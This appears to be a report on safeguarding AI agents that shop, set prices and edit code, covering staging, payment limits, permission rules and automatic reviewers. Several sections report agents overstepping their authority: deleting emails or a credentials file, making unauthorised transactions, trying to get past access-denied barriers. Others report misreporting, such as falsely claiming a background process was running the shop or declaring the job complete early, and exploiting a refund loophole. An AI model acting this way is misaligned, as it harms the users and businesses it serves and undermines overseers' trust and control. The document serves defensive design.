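**Nobody has tried the compensating action.** A "cancel hotel" step in a plan may rely on a tool that has never cancelled anything. The operator can test it by booking a cheap room through the same interface, cancelling it and waiting for the refund. Sending the cancellation twice is also worthwhile, because the reply to a cancellation can get lost too, and a refund needs a request key just as a payment does. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation as a case they haven't yet tested.

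The test should include a step that stops halfway. In four jobs where Sah and colleagues interrupted a change in the middle, retrying never worked, with or without keys. Checking the state first worked in only one, a software deployment where the agent could see that the new version was already in place. In another, the interrupted Git command had left a lock file that prevented Git from continuing.

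**The undo window closes before the job ends.** The hotel's cancellation deadline is 6pm on Friday, but the manager who has to approve the flight may not answer until seven. If the agent has three bookings to cancel and each can take 20 minutes, it has to start by five. The harness can calculate that time at the beginning and start cancelling then if the manager hasn't answered, so the model doesn't have to remember it.

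**Other people can change the same thing.** A colleague may have added two rooms to the agent's hotel booking, and cancelling the booking would cancel those too. The one-writer rule in STRATUS doesn't apply to colleagues or customers. Before cancelling, the harness should compare the booking with the version the agent left and, if the two differ, ask a person what to do.

**The compensating action itself needs permission.** An account that can make bookings may have no right to cancel them, or every refund may need approval from a supervisor who is unavailable. A safety check can also block the cancellation. On airline tasks, cancelling a reservation was one of the two actions that *POLAR* blocked most, because it found no way to reverse the cancellation. Before the agent makes the hotel booking, its account should have the right to cancel it, and whoever approves the booking should approve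 its cancellation at the same time.

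## Rehearsing, staging and capping commerce actions before they take effect

A company can approve a cancellation in advance only if the action can be cancelled, so irreversible actions need safeguards before they take effect. A deployer can start by having the agent rehearse, because rehearsal requires no change to the live shop.

### Practising in a simulated shop

Researchers can build an artificial market, though they cannot copy a live one. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) describes a fictional clothing shop, Ostrelle, which agents run for 30 to 365 simulated days. The shop uses Medusa, open-source software built for real online shops. The agent has 29 merchant tools for tasks such as setting prices, ordering stock, shipping orders and refunding returns. It takes over a business with 18 months of invented history, including 3,320 orders and about 2,500 customers, and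 can buy from 40 suppliers that differ in price, speed and reliability.

A hidden model simulates customer demand. For each 12-hour window, it calculates how many people buy each product, based on the product's popularity, price, listing quality and availability, and on the season. The agent sees only the resulting sales. Scripted events also disturb the market. The platform announces some and the trade press hints at others, but a few come without warning, so the agent can detect an unannounced crash in demand only from its own sales.

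The agent gets 11 to 20 operations per window, and every tool call except a status check uses one. The simulated clock moves only when the agent uses an operation or ends the window, so a slow model isn't at a disadvantage. Because the same sequence of actions always produces the same result, a researcher can rerun a bad month with one decision changed.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues tested seven models on 11 scenarios of 30 to 45 days. Each scenario came in three versions, for 33 cells in total, and each model tried every cell three times. The score runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on how much the shop's assets grew, and less on prompt service and attending every window.

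| Operator | Mean score | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Smart-triage, a scripted policy | 0.764 | 97% |
| Human experts | 0.708 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model | 0.700 | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.668 | 36% |
| Rule-based, a scripted checklist | 0.638 | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2, the weakest model | 0.387 | 8% |

The gap between 49% and 97% exaggerates how far the models fall behind. The researchers normally set the pass mark for each cell halfway between the scores of the two best honest scripts. Smart-triage was usually the best script, so this method almost guaranteed that it passed. Mean scores are a fairer comparison, and on those the best model comes much closer to smart-triage.

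The human lead also depends on which attempts are counted. The researchers kept one human result per cell, and in three cells they replaced an earlier attempt, twice with a coached retry. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average to 0.656, below the two best models.

The mistakes are more useful to a deployer than the ranking. In 26% of runs, the agent bought too little stock or bought it too late. Agents also offered partial refunds, which customers rejected, and the shop then paid a fine that made the return cost more than a full refund would have.

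Another kind of failure appeared only in a separate test that lasted a simulated year. In four of its nine attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed that a background process was running the shop, and then waited. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the job complete about halfway through the year. Most models still did far better in this test than in the short scenarios, and four scored above 0.96, but they had a different harness and faced no scripted shocks.

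A company would much rather discover this in a rehearsal. A short run cost about $1 with the cheapest models and $31 with Claude Fable 5, and a full year cost $185 on average. In the formula for the expected cost of a try, rehearsing reduces the loss from an uncaught mistake to the price of the computing.

Practice can also improve the agent. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on five short scenarios and tested it on the other 11. The share of profitable runs rose from 3% to 72%. The model learned to ship and refund more reliably but still rarely changed prices or restocked. All the scenarios took place in the same simulated shop, so the result doesn't show that practice carries over to a real one.

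### What simulated customers leave out

Simulated customers follow their designers' assumptions. StoreBench has no advertising, and its rivals follow scripts. One day's popularity doesn't affect the next day's demand, so news of a bargain can't spread by word of mouth.

Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MerchantBench*, used more real data. Their simulated year includes 98,843 products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, with each product's actual daily demand. But a sales history doesn't show what customers would have done at a price nobody charged. To fill that gap, the simulator multiplies demand by:

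(price ÷ reference price)^(−ε)

Here ε is the product's price elasticity, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. If an agent lists a $200 grinder at $20, an elasticity of 1 gives ten times as many orders, and an elasticity of 2 gives a hundred times as many. The simulated cost of a pricing mistake therefore depends heavily on an elasticity that the shop may never have measured.

The choice of simulator also changes which model ranks highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came first of seven in StoreBench but last of eight in MerchantBench, under both harnesses that Shi and colleagues tried. GPT-5.6 Sol was sixth in StoreBench but had the highest average in MerchantBench. The comparison with people also changes, with the best set-up in MerchantBench ending with only 27.3% of the assets that three people without e-commerce experience achieved. These differences may arise partly because StoreBench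 stops rewarding growth beyond what the best script earns, while MerchantBench has no such ceiling.

A single total, such as profit, can also hide the losses that a deployer most wants to prevent. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run up to four stores for a simulated year and negotiate with suppliers, about a quarter of whom were fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but ranked 16th of the 18 at avoiding fraud.

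An agent may also learn habits that work only because of a flaw in the simulator. In an early version of StoreBench, an agent got full credit for settling a return with a refund of 80 cents on the dollar, so the best strategy was to underpay every customer. Raghuvanshi and colleagues found this and several similar loopholes, partly by auditing 756 runs, and closed them. A company that builds its own simulator should expect to find loopholes too.

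Rehearsal is therefore better at showing whether an agent keeps working and its limits hold than at predicting revenue. The same caution applies to forecasts in commercial tools. Amazon's assistant lets sellers ask, for example, what would happen if demand fell by 10%, and shows the projected effects before they commit. The projections can reveal that a plan would run out of cash, but they are still predictions about customers.

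### Storing a change before anyone applies it

After rehearsal, the deployer can let the agent work on the real shop without letting it change anything by itself. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes Anthropic's design for this, in which the model proposes a change and a person or a policy applies it.

The shopping agent can search and fill a basket for the customer. Its checkout tool shows the basket with an order button that only the customer can press. The agent's interface has no function for charging a card, so the agent can't pay even if malicious instructions in a product review lead it to try. Under this design, the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought for $31.43 without asking would have stayed in the basket. The protection disappears if the agent has another way to pay, such as a browser logged in to an account with a saved card.

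The merchant agent, which works for the seller, needs to change prices and campaigns. If it wants to cut a grinder from $200 to $180, the change goes through these steps:

1. The agent looks up the grinder. The server returns the listing's ID and records that it has given this ID to this session.
2. The agent requests the new price using that ID. The server refuses any ID that it didn't supply, whether the model invented it, a user pasted it in or someone planted it in a review.
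3. The server stores the proposal under a new ID of its own. The shop still shows $200.
4. A manager approves the proposal with a button in the seller's portal. A confirmation on the command line or in the agent platform's own approval prompt also counts.
5. The tool that applies changes accepts only an approved ID. It checks the change against the limits again, and then the shop shows $180.

The approval happens outside the chat, so a message claiming the manager has agreed has no effect. This holds whether the agent misunderstood a remark or an attacker wrote the message.

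The second check matters because conditions can change between the proposal and the approval. If the company lowers its maximum price cut from 15% to 5% in the meantime, the 10% cut no longer passes. It would also be sensible to cancel the approval if somebody else has changed the price since the manager saw it.

In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the stored proposal is an R1 action, since the agent can withdraw it before any outsider has seen it. Publishing the price still belongs to a higher class. Staging therefore lets the agent work by trial and error, for example by drafting ten price lists and discarding nine.

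The evidence for the design comes from its supplier. Shazal and Koen report that companies in retail, travel and other industries use such agents and have seen larger baskets, but they don't report how many mistakes staging prevented. The ID check stops the agent from changing a product it never looked up, but not from choosing the wrong product among several it looked up. The approver has to catch that mistake, which is easier if the screen shows the product's picture, the percentage change and the profit left on each sale.

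### Why limits belong on the result

The design also caps price changes, discounts, restocking and campaign budgets, because some proposals are too large for anyone to approve in a hurry. Shazal and Koen advise checking the state that would result from a change against each cap, rather than the request alone.

Suppose a shop lets its agent order up to $1,000 of stock a week. The agent orders $600 of grinders on Monday and $600 of kettles on Tuesday. A check on each request passes both, because $600 is less than $1,000, and the shop has committed $1,200. A check on the result passes the first order, which brings the total to $600, and refuses the second. The rule is:

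amount already spent + amount committed but not yet paid + new order ≤ cap

This check can still fail if both requests arrive at the same moment. The server reads a total of $0 for each one, so each $600 request fits under the cap and passes. To prevent this, the server has to finish one change before it checks the next. Shazal and Koen do this within each session, because agents retry, rephrase and send requests in parallel in ways that a person clicking a button doesn't. If several agents share one budget, they need the same protection across all their sessions.

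Price limits can fail more gradually. If each change may lower the price by at most 10%, 22 permitted cuts in a row take a $200 grinder below $20. Measuring every change from the price at the start of the week would prevent this, as would a fixed floor, such as the $120 the shop paid for the grinder.

### Limits attached to the payment

A company's server can't enforce its limits when the agent buys from somebody else's shop. Payment protocols address this by attaching the limits to the payment, so another party can refuse a charge that breaks them.

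In OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the agent's side exchanges the customer's card for a token. The protocol's *Delegate payment* specifies that the token works once, for one merchant and one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The token request can include an idempotency key so that a retry doesn't create a second token.

If the customer wants a hand-cranked grinder and the token allows up to $110, the agent can't use it to buy the $200 electric one. It could still buy a $95 electric grinder from the same shop, because the token doesn't restrict which product the agent buys.

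Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers the goods. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent needs two signed permissions, called mandates. The merchant checks the purchase mandate, and the payment companies check the payment mandate. If the customer is present, they see the final basket and approve it directly. If not, they sign an open mandate beforehand that sets conditions. The agent later fills in the details and signs a closed mandate, and the merchant and payment companies check that it meets the customer's conditions. These checks and the screen where the customer gives consent must run in ordinary code, not in a language model.

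AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions on the agent's payments. The customer can set a range for the amount, name the permitted merchants and payment methods, and restrict the dates on which the agent may pay. If the agent may buy repeatedly, a budget condition compares the total of the new payment and all earlier ones with the limit. The stock example needed the same check on the result. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. In the specification's example, the agent has one hour to spend up to $200 at one shop, and spends $199.

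The same document shows how a cap can go wrong. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, apparently in dollars. If one system read the figure as cents and another as dollars, their caps would differ by a factor of 100. An operator can easily test for this by attempting a purchase just above the limit and checking that the payment fails.

| Arrangement | What limits the payment | Purchases per approval |
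|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol token | Amount, merchant, checkout session, expiry | One |
| AP2, customer present | The exact basket and amount that the customer approves | One |
| AP2, customer absent | Conditions such as amount, merchants, dates and expiry | One, or several within a budget |

These limits reduce the largest possible loss but do not make a purchase reversible. The signed records may help in a dispute, though AP2 leaves the procedure for resolving disputes to others.

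### How far the protocols had got by late 2026

The newest consumer product requires the user to approve every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (13 November 2026) announces a wallet built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, initially for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. The agent pays without access to the card details. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, but some retailers ban agents from their sites.

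OpenAI launched an earlier shopping feature, Instant Checkout, in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The Agentic Commerce Protocol continued, and Eco's vendor guide, *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, lists a stable version from April 2026.

Purchases without the customer present are less established. AP2 is still at version 0.2, and Lumar's *AP2*, a software vendor's assessment from July 2026, describes its adoption as being in early pilots. Google has given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing common specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes Verifiable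 Intent as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised.

Mastercard wants agents to pay with a tokenized version of the customer's chosen card, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa launched a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

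Support for mandates is optional in at least one major shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP). UCP's *AP2 Mandates* activates them only when both the shop and the agent's platform declare support. An operator who plans to rely on a signed budget should therefore confirm that someone enforces it at the shops the agent will use. Where no one does, a prepaid card with a small balance is a cruder limit that works almost anywhere.

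### Holding orders and releasing changes gradually

A delay between order and dispatch gives a shop time to notice mistakes that passed every check. If the shop that listed its $200 grinder at $20 holds every order for an hour before packing, and somebody notices the error after 30 minutes, all 60 grinders are still in the warehouse. If the shop's terms allow it to cancel orders before dispatch, the mistake costs only the $300 in vouchers.

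The hour helps only if something checks the orders during it. A simple rule could alert a manager whenever an item sells for less than it cost the shop. The shop can also hold only suspicious orders, such as those priced more than 30% below usual, and dispatch the rest at once. It should also wait to capture the payment.

Buying agents can use a delay as well. AP2's date condition can set the earliest day the agent may pay. The customer could use the time to reconsider, as long as the payment provider lets them withdraw the permission. However, the price may change or the item may sell out in the meantime.

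Partial release limits how many people a mistake reaches. If the shop shows the new price to only 5% of shoppers at first, the $10,800 loss from the price error falls to about $540. But the loss keeps growing until someone notices, and if that takes ten hours instead of 30 minutes, it reaches $10,800 again. Limiting the quantity caps the total loss. If the shop offers only five grinders at the new price, it can lose at most $900, however long the error lasts. A quantity limit also works on a marketplace that doesn't let sellers show different prices to different shoppers.

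A small release reveals large mistakes much faster than small ones. In an invented example, a shop has 10,000 visitors a day, and 2% of them normally buy. The 5% group has 500 visitors and about ten expected orders a day. If a wrong price brings 50 orders instead, the shop can see the problem within hours. If a sensible price cut raises the share of buyers from 2% to 2.4%, detecting this takes about 10,000 visitors, or 20 days, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection. By then the season or a competitor's price may have changed.

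The same method works for messages. An agent that has to email 12,000 customers can send the first 100, wait an hour for complaints and bounced addresses, then send the rest. For changes to the agent itself, Shazal and Koen recommend trying new instructions on a small group first, because a faulty instruction would otherwise reach every user at once. They also suggest keeping a switch that turns off a single skill and making no changes to the agent just before peak periods.

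### What waiting for approval costs

Companies buy agents partly for speed, and they lose much of it when a proposed action waits in a queue until Monday. The delay depends on who has to approve the action. Staging a purchase for a customer at checkout adds a few seconds at most, because the customer would have pressed a button anyway. A price change can wait much longer if the manager who has to approve it is asleep or in a meeting.

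The decision itself is usually quick. In StoreBench, human experts took a median of 5.1 hours, including breaks, to run the shop for a simulated month or so. They were allowed between 660 and 1,400 operations, depending on the scenario, so if they used them all, each operation averaged between 13 and 28 seconds. Many operations were only lookups, so a careful decision about a price probably took longer.

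Waiting for a review can cost a shop more than the reviewer's time. At the earlier expected cost of $42.40 per live price change, a manager who catches half of the wrong prices saves an average of $21.20 per change. Each review takes 30 seconds, which costs $0.30 at $36 an hour. If the outdated price loses the shop $10 an hour in profit, the review is worthwhile only when the manager answers within about two hours.

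Speed can also make an agent's work worse. Some models in StoreBench wrote scripts that shipped, refunded or restocked in bulk, and these scripts often acted on outdated information. Muse Spark 1.2 averaged 0.34 in runs where it used such scripts and 0.43 in runs where it called the tools directly. The difference might have other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that saving time is always a gain.

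Amazon reports that sellers accept nearly 90% of its assistant's recommendations. If sellers are judging well, their review helps only in the roughly one in ten cases where they reject a recommendation. But the acceptance rate would look the same if they approved most recommendations without reading them, so a company should plant a few wrong ones and check whether sellers reject them.

In Shazal and Koen's design, either a person or a policy can apply a change. A rule can release an action immediately if its worst possible result is small and the server can verify the conditions itself. The thresholds below are illustrative.

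| Action | A rule can release it if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Price change | It stays within 3% of Monday's price and above cost | A manager approves it |
| Restocking | The supplier is known, the order is cancellable and the week's total stays under the cap | A buyer approves it |
| Refund | The item has come back and the amount equals what the customer paid | Customer service decides |
| Message | It uses approved wording and goes to one customer about their own order | Somebody reads it first |

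Small changes may not justify a review. Suppose a wrong price within the 3% band costs $1 if someone corrects it and $5 if nobody does. With the same error and recovery rates as before, the expected cost is $0.52, and a reviewer who catches half of the errors saves $0.26, less than the $0.30 cost of the review. If an agent proposes 100 changes a day and rules release 90 of them without review, the manager spends five minutes on the remaining ten instead of 50 minutes on all of them.

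The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. Refusing by default is safe for a discount, because the old price stays in place. But refusing a restocking order can leave a shelf empty and lose sales, and refusing a refund can miss a deadline. So a discount proposal can expire after a few hours, while an unanswered restocking order can go to a second approver. If that person doesn't answer either, the system can order a smaller quantity that fits the rule.

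## Setting the permissions

Rules that release a small price change and hold a large one cover a single kind of tool call. A permission policy needs a rule for every call the agent can make, and five rules are enough for most firms:

- Run: the harness carries out the call and logs it.
- Run and report: the call goes ahead, and a named person hears about it while they can still undo it.
- Run within a budget: the call goes ahead until the agent reaches a limit on money, calls or people affected. After that, the agent has to ask.
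- Ask each time: the harness holds the call until a person approves it.
- Refuse: the harness rejects the call, whatever anyone writes in the conversation. If the job needs doing, a person does it with their own login.

### Combining class and severity

To choose a rule, an operator needs the call's reversibility class (R0 to R4) and a judgment of how much harm an uncorrected mistake would do.

| What it takes to undo the call | Little harm if a mistake stands | Great harm if a mistake stands |
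|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it changes nothing (R0) | Run | Run, but only on data the job needs |
| The agent restores the earlier state (R1) | Run and report | Run and report if someone has tested the undo and will read the report in time, otherwise ask |
| A further action at a known cost (R2) | Run within a budget | Ask each time |
| Other people or open-ended work (R3) | Ask each time | Ask each time, with a second approver |
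| Nothing works (R4) | Run within a budget | Refuse |

The budget for minor irreversible calls is looser than Waghmare and Sufi's suggested rules, which would require a person to authorise every thank-you email. If the agent may send 50 messages a day, each in approved wording and about the customer's own order, a mistake reaches at most 50 people a day. Refusing severe irreversible calls is stricter than their rules, which let a person authorise them. Approvers often click yes without reading, and someone who has to do the job by hand is more likely to think about it.

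Read access needs limits too, because an agent can't leak a salary sheet that its account can't open. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 25,207 runs by 13 models with no attacker involved. When agents exceeded their authority, they mostly did so by collecting too much data early in the job.

### One shop, three agents

Suppose the shop that sells the $200 coffee grinder uses one agent for its website code, one for its spreadsheets and one for prices and stock. The limits below are invented.

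| Agent | Tool call | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Run tests in its container | Run | The firm can discard the container |
| Code | Edit files on its own branch | Run and report | Git restores the files, and a reviewer sees every change |
| Code | Rent a test server | Budget of $20 a day | Shutting the server down stops the cost |
| Code | Merge into the main branch | Ask each time | The merge starts a release, and customers pay through the new code |
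| Code | Delete a production database | Refuse | The backups may disappear with it |
| Spreadsheets | Read the sales workbook | Run | Nothing changes, and the agent can't send the data out |
| Spreadsheets | Change formulas in a private copy | Run and report | The original stays intact, and the report compares control totals |
| Spreadsheets | Correct the team's shared stock list | Budget of ten cells a day | Colleagues may have used the old figure, but a note to them usually puts that right |
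| Spreadsheets | Change quantities in the sheet that the ordering software reads | Ask each time | The supplier receives the order at midnight |
| Spreadsheets | Email a workbook to an outside address | Refuse | Nobody can take back what the recipient has read |
| Shop | Look up stock and sales | Run | Nothing changes |
| Shop | Edit an unpublished listing | Run and report | No customer has seen it |
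| Shop | Order from a known supplier on cancellable terms | Budget of $1,000 a week | The firm knows the cancellation fee |
| Shop | Change a live price by more than 3% | Ask each time | Customers can buy before anyone corrects it |
| Shop | Pay a new supplier by instant transfer | Refuse | Only the recipient can return the money |

One tool can need several permission rules. The spreadsheet agent, for example, uses the same write function for its private copy and for the sheet that feeds the ordering software. The harness therefore has to check the file, amount or recipient in each call before it chooses a rule.

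The code agent's freedom on its branch also depends on Git tracking the files. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an example from research by Qu and colleagues in which Claude Code, asked to clean up, deleted the only copy of a production credentials file. Developers usually keep such files out of Git, so the harness should ask for confirmation before the agent deletes anything that Git doesn't track.

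### Keeping the rules outside the model

An operator could write all 15 rules into the agent's prompt, but the model can misread a prompt or lose part of it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces older text in the agent's context with a shorter version. Compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the agent began clearing the inbox. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer.

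The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The commands in Yue's screenshot moved mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so much of it was probably recoverable. SmarterArticles reports that when Yue later asked whether the agent remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply is consistent with Yue's explanation, because the question had repeated the instruction.

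A narrower credential would have prevented the deletions. With Gmail's read-only access, the agent could have made its suggestions but could not have deleted anything, whatever its context contained. A stop button in the harness would have limited the damage, because it ends the agent's loop instead of adding another message for the model to interpret. The button has to work from a phone if the user will be on one.

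The shop can enforce its own refusals in the same way, by giving the code agent no production key, the spreadsheet agent no outside email and the shop agent no right to add a payee. PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file, so the shop also has to search for stray credentials.

The agent mustn't be able to loosen the rules either. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code ignores a project's own settings files if they set its automatic mode as the default, which is sensible because an agent may be able to edit those files. OpenAI uses a requirements file to restrict Codex to two sandboxed modes within the company, so employees can't switch to full access.

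### How often agents exceed their authority

Enforcement would matter less if agents reliably stayed within what the user had authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), of Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, tested whether agents do so in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They started from 44 real cases and built 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a coding error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps by posting the user's code there. Each task could be completed safely, but the researchers also left an unauthorised route open.

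Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best set-up to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Runs in which the agent completed the task were about as likely as runs overall to include an unauthorised action (19.1%).

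These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations that encourage it. The runs lasted about five minutes at most, and a model played the user. The researchers also counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others. Zhang and colleagues don't give separate rates for software and e-commerce.

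Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the rest. This difference may not mean that asking prevents overstepping, because in 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after its first unauthorised action.

The researchers also ran 30 tasks three times each in every set-up. At least one of the three runs went out of bounds in 24.3% of cases. That share would have been about 47% if each run had gone out of bounds independently at the overall rate of 19.2%. Agents apparently tend to go out of bounds repeatedly on the same tasks, so a firm can find many of those tasks by rehearsing each one a few times.

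Newer models do better, though unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplace software, including email, web browsing and sales tools. OpenAI deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions confusing. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user.

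| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The written policy more than halved the overall rate for the older model, so a prompt is well worth writing. But even the newer model, with the policy, made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of these deliberately hard tests, though it destroyed nothing. A firm that looked only at the destructive-action row would underestimate the risk of a buying agent. OpenAI warns, about related tests, that the absence of failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

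Agents may also try to get around a refusal. In another of the card's tests, the agent met a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. Refusing access through one tool is therefore weak protection if another route stays open.

These results may already be out of date. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back a later Astra model in September because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. In November the company released GPT-6.2, which has its own system card (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

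### How people supervise agents

Much of what is known about how agents are supervised in practice comes from Anthropic's February 2026 measurements. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers using its models through its API. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

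Claude classified the calls behind those percentages, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the real level is probably lower. Claude also couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Counting calls gives extra weight to coding, because a programming job may involve hundreds of small edits while a purchase involves a handful of calls. The share of irreversible actions in a shop could therefore be far above 0.8%, so a firm should measure its own.

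Supervision was less common on harder tasks, with people appearing to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

Anthropic also studied how users of Claude Code change with experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop checking each step and watch the work, intervening when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action and should ask whether people are in a position to intervene.

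Watching and interrupting works well in code, where the user can stop the agent after a bad edit and still undo it. Interrupting a shop agent doesn't help once it has emailed 12,000 customers. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before release. Watching and interrupting is therefore a reasonable substitute for approval only when someone will notice a mistake while it can still be undone.

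### When people stop reading the requests

A weakness of relying on approval is that people may accept requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a careful person would accept most of them too. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one request partway through with a clearly dangerous command.

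Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better on code they care about. Those who reached 50 requests may also have clicked through requests faster from the start. Anthropic sells the automatic alternative it compared with people, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

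Still, a manager who caught only 13.6% of the wrong prices in the earlier example would save $5.77 per change, compared with $21.20 for one who caught half. That exceeds the $0.30 cost of the review, but a delay of about half an hour, at $10 an hour in lost profit, would use up most of the gain.

The most direct remedy is to ask the user less often. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex, gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, but OpenAI sent them to a second model instead, which approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

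### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

Claude Code's automatic mode also uses a second model to review tool calls, but read-only calls and edits inside the project folder skip this review. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it so that they can't bias its decision toward approval.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
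|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's reviewer, real actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code's reviewer, the testers' dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | No figure |
| Codex's reviewer, invented overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% of 1,053 | No figure |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The 17% also comes from a very small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

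Suppose 20 of an agent's next 10,000 calls are dangerous (an invented figure). At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would stop about 17 of them, let three through and block 40 harmless calls. Three misses may be acceptable if they are edits that someone can undo, but not if one of them deletes the production database, so the policy blocks that call outright. Claude Code has a similar category of calls that the reviewer is designed never to approve, mainly those that send code or secrets outside. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

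In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't authorised it to overwrite the shared version history. Trębacz and colleagues note that Codex's reviewer never sees actions inside the sandbox, and that testers misled it into approving commands.

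Both companies developed their reviewers for coding agents. If a shop agent sets the grinder's price to $20, nothing in the call looks dangerous. A reviewer given only the user's messages and the tool calls would also lack the $200 price the agent looked up earlier, because that price is in a tool result. A fixed rule on the shop's server that rejects any price below cost would catch this mistake every time. Automatic reviewers are more useful for judgments a fixed rule can't express, such as whether an email promises a customer something the shop doesn't offer.

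### Showing the approver what cannot be undone

When a call needs a person's approval, the request should state what will be hard to undo. Many requests show only the command or the new value. For a merge, the shop's screen could read, "This starts a release immediately. Rolling back takes five minutes and won't reverse payments taken before then." For a price change, it could show the old and new prices, the profit on each sale and the number of people viewing the item. The harness should fill in these facts from its own records, because an agent that has misunderstood the job will probably describe it wrongly.

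Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code already gives its automatic reviewer a list of the files changed since the last commit. A human approver could use the same list.

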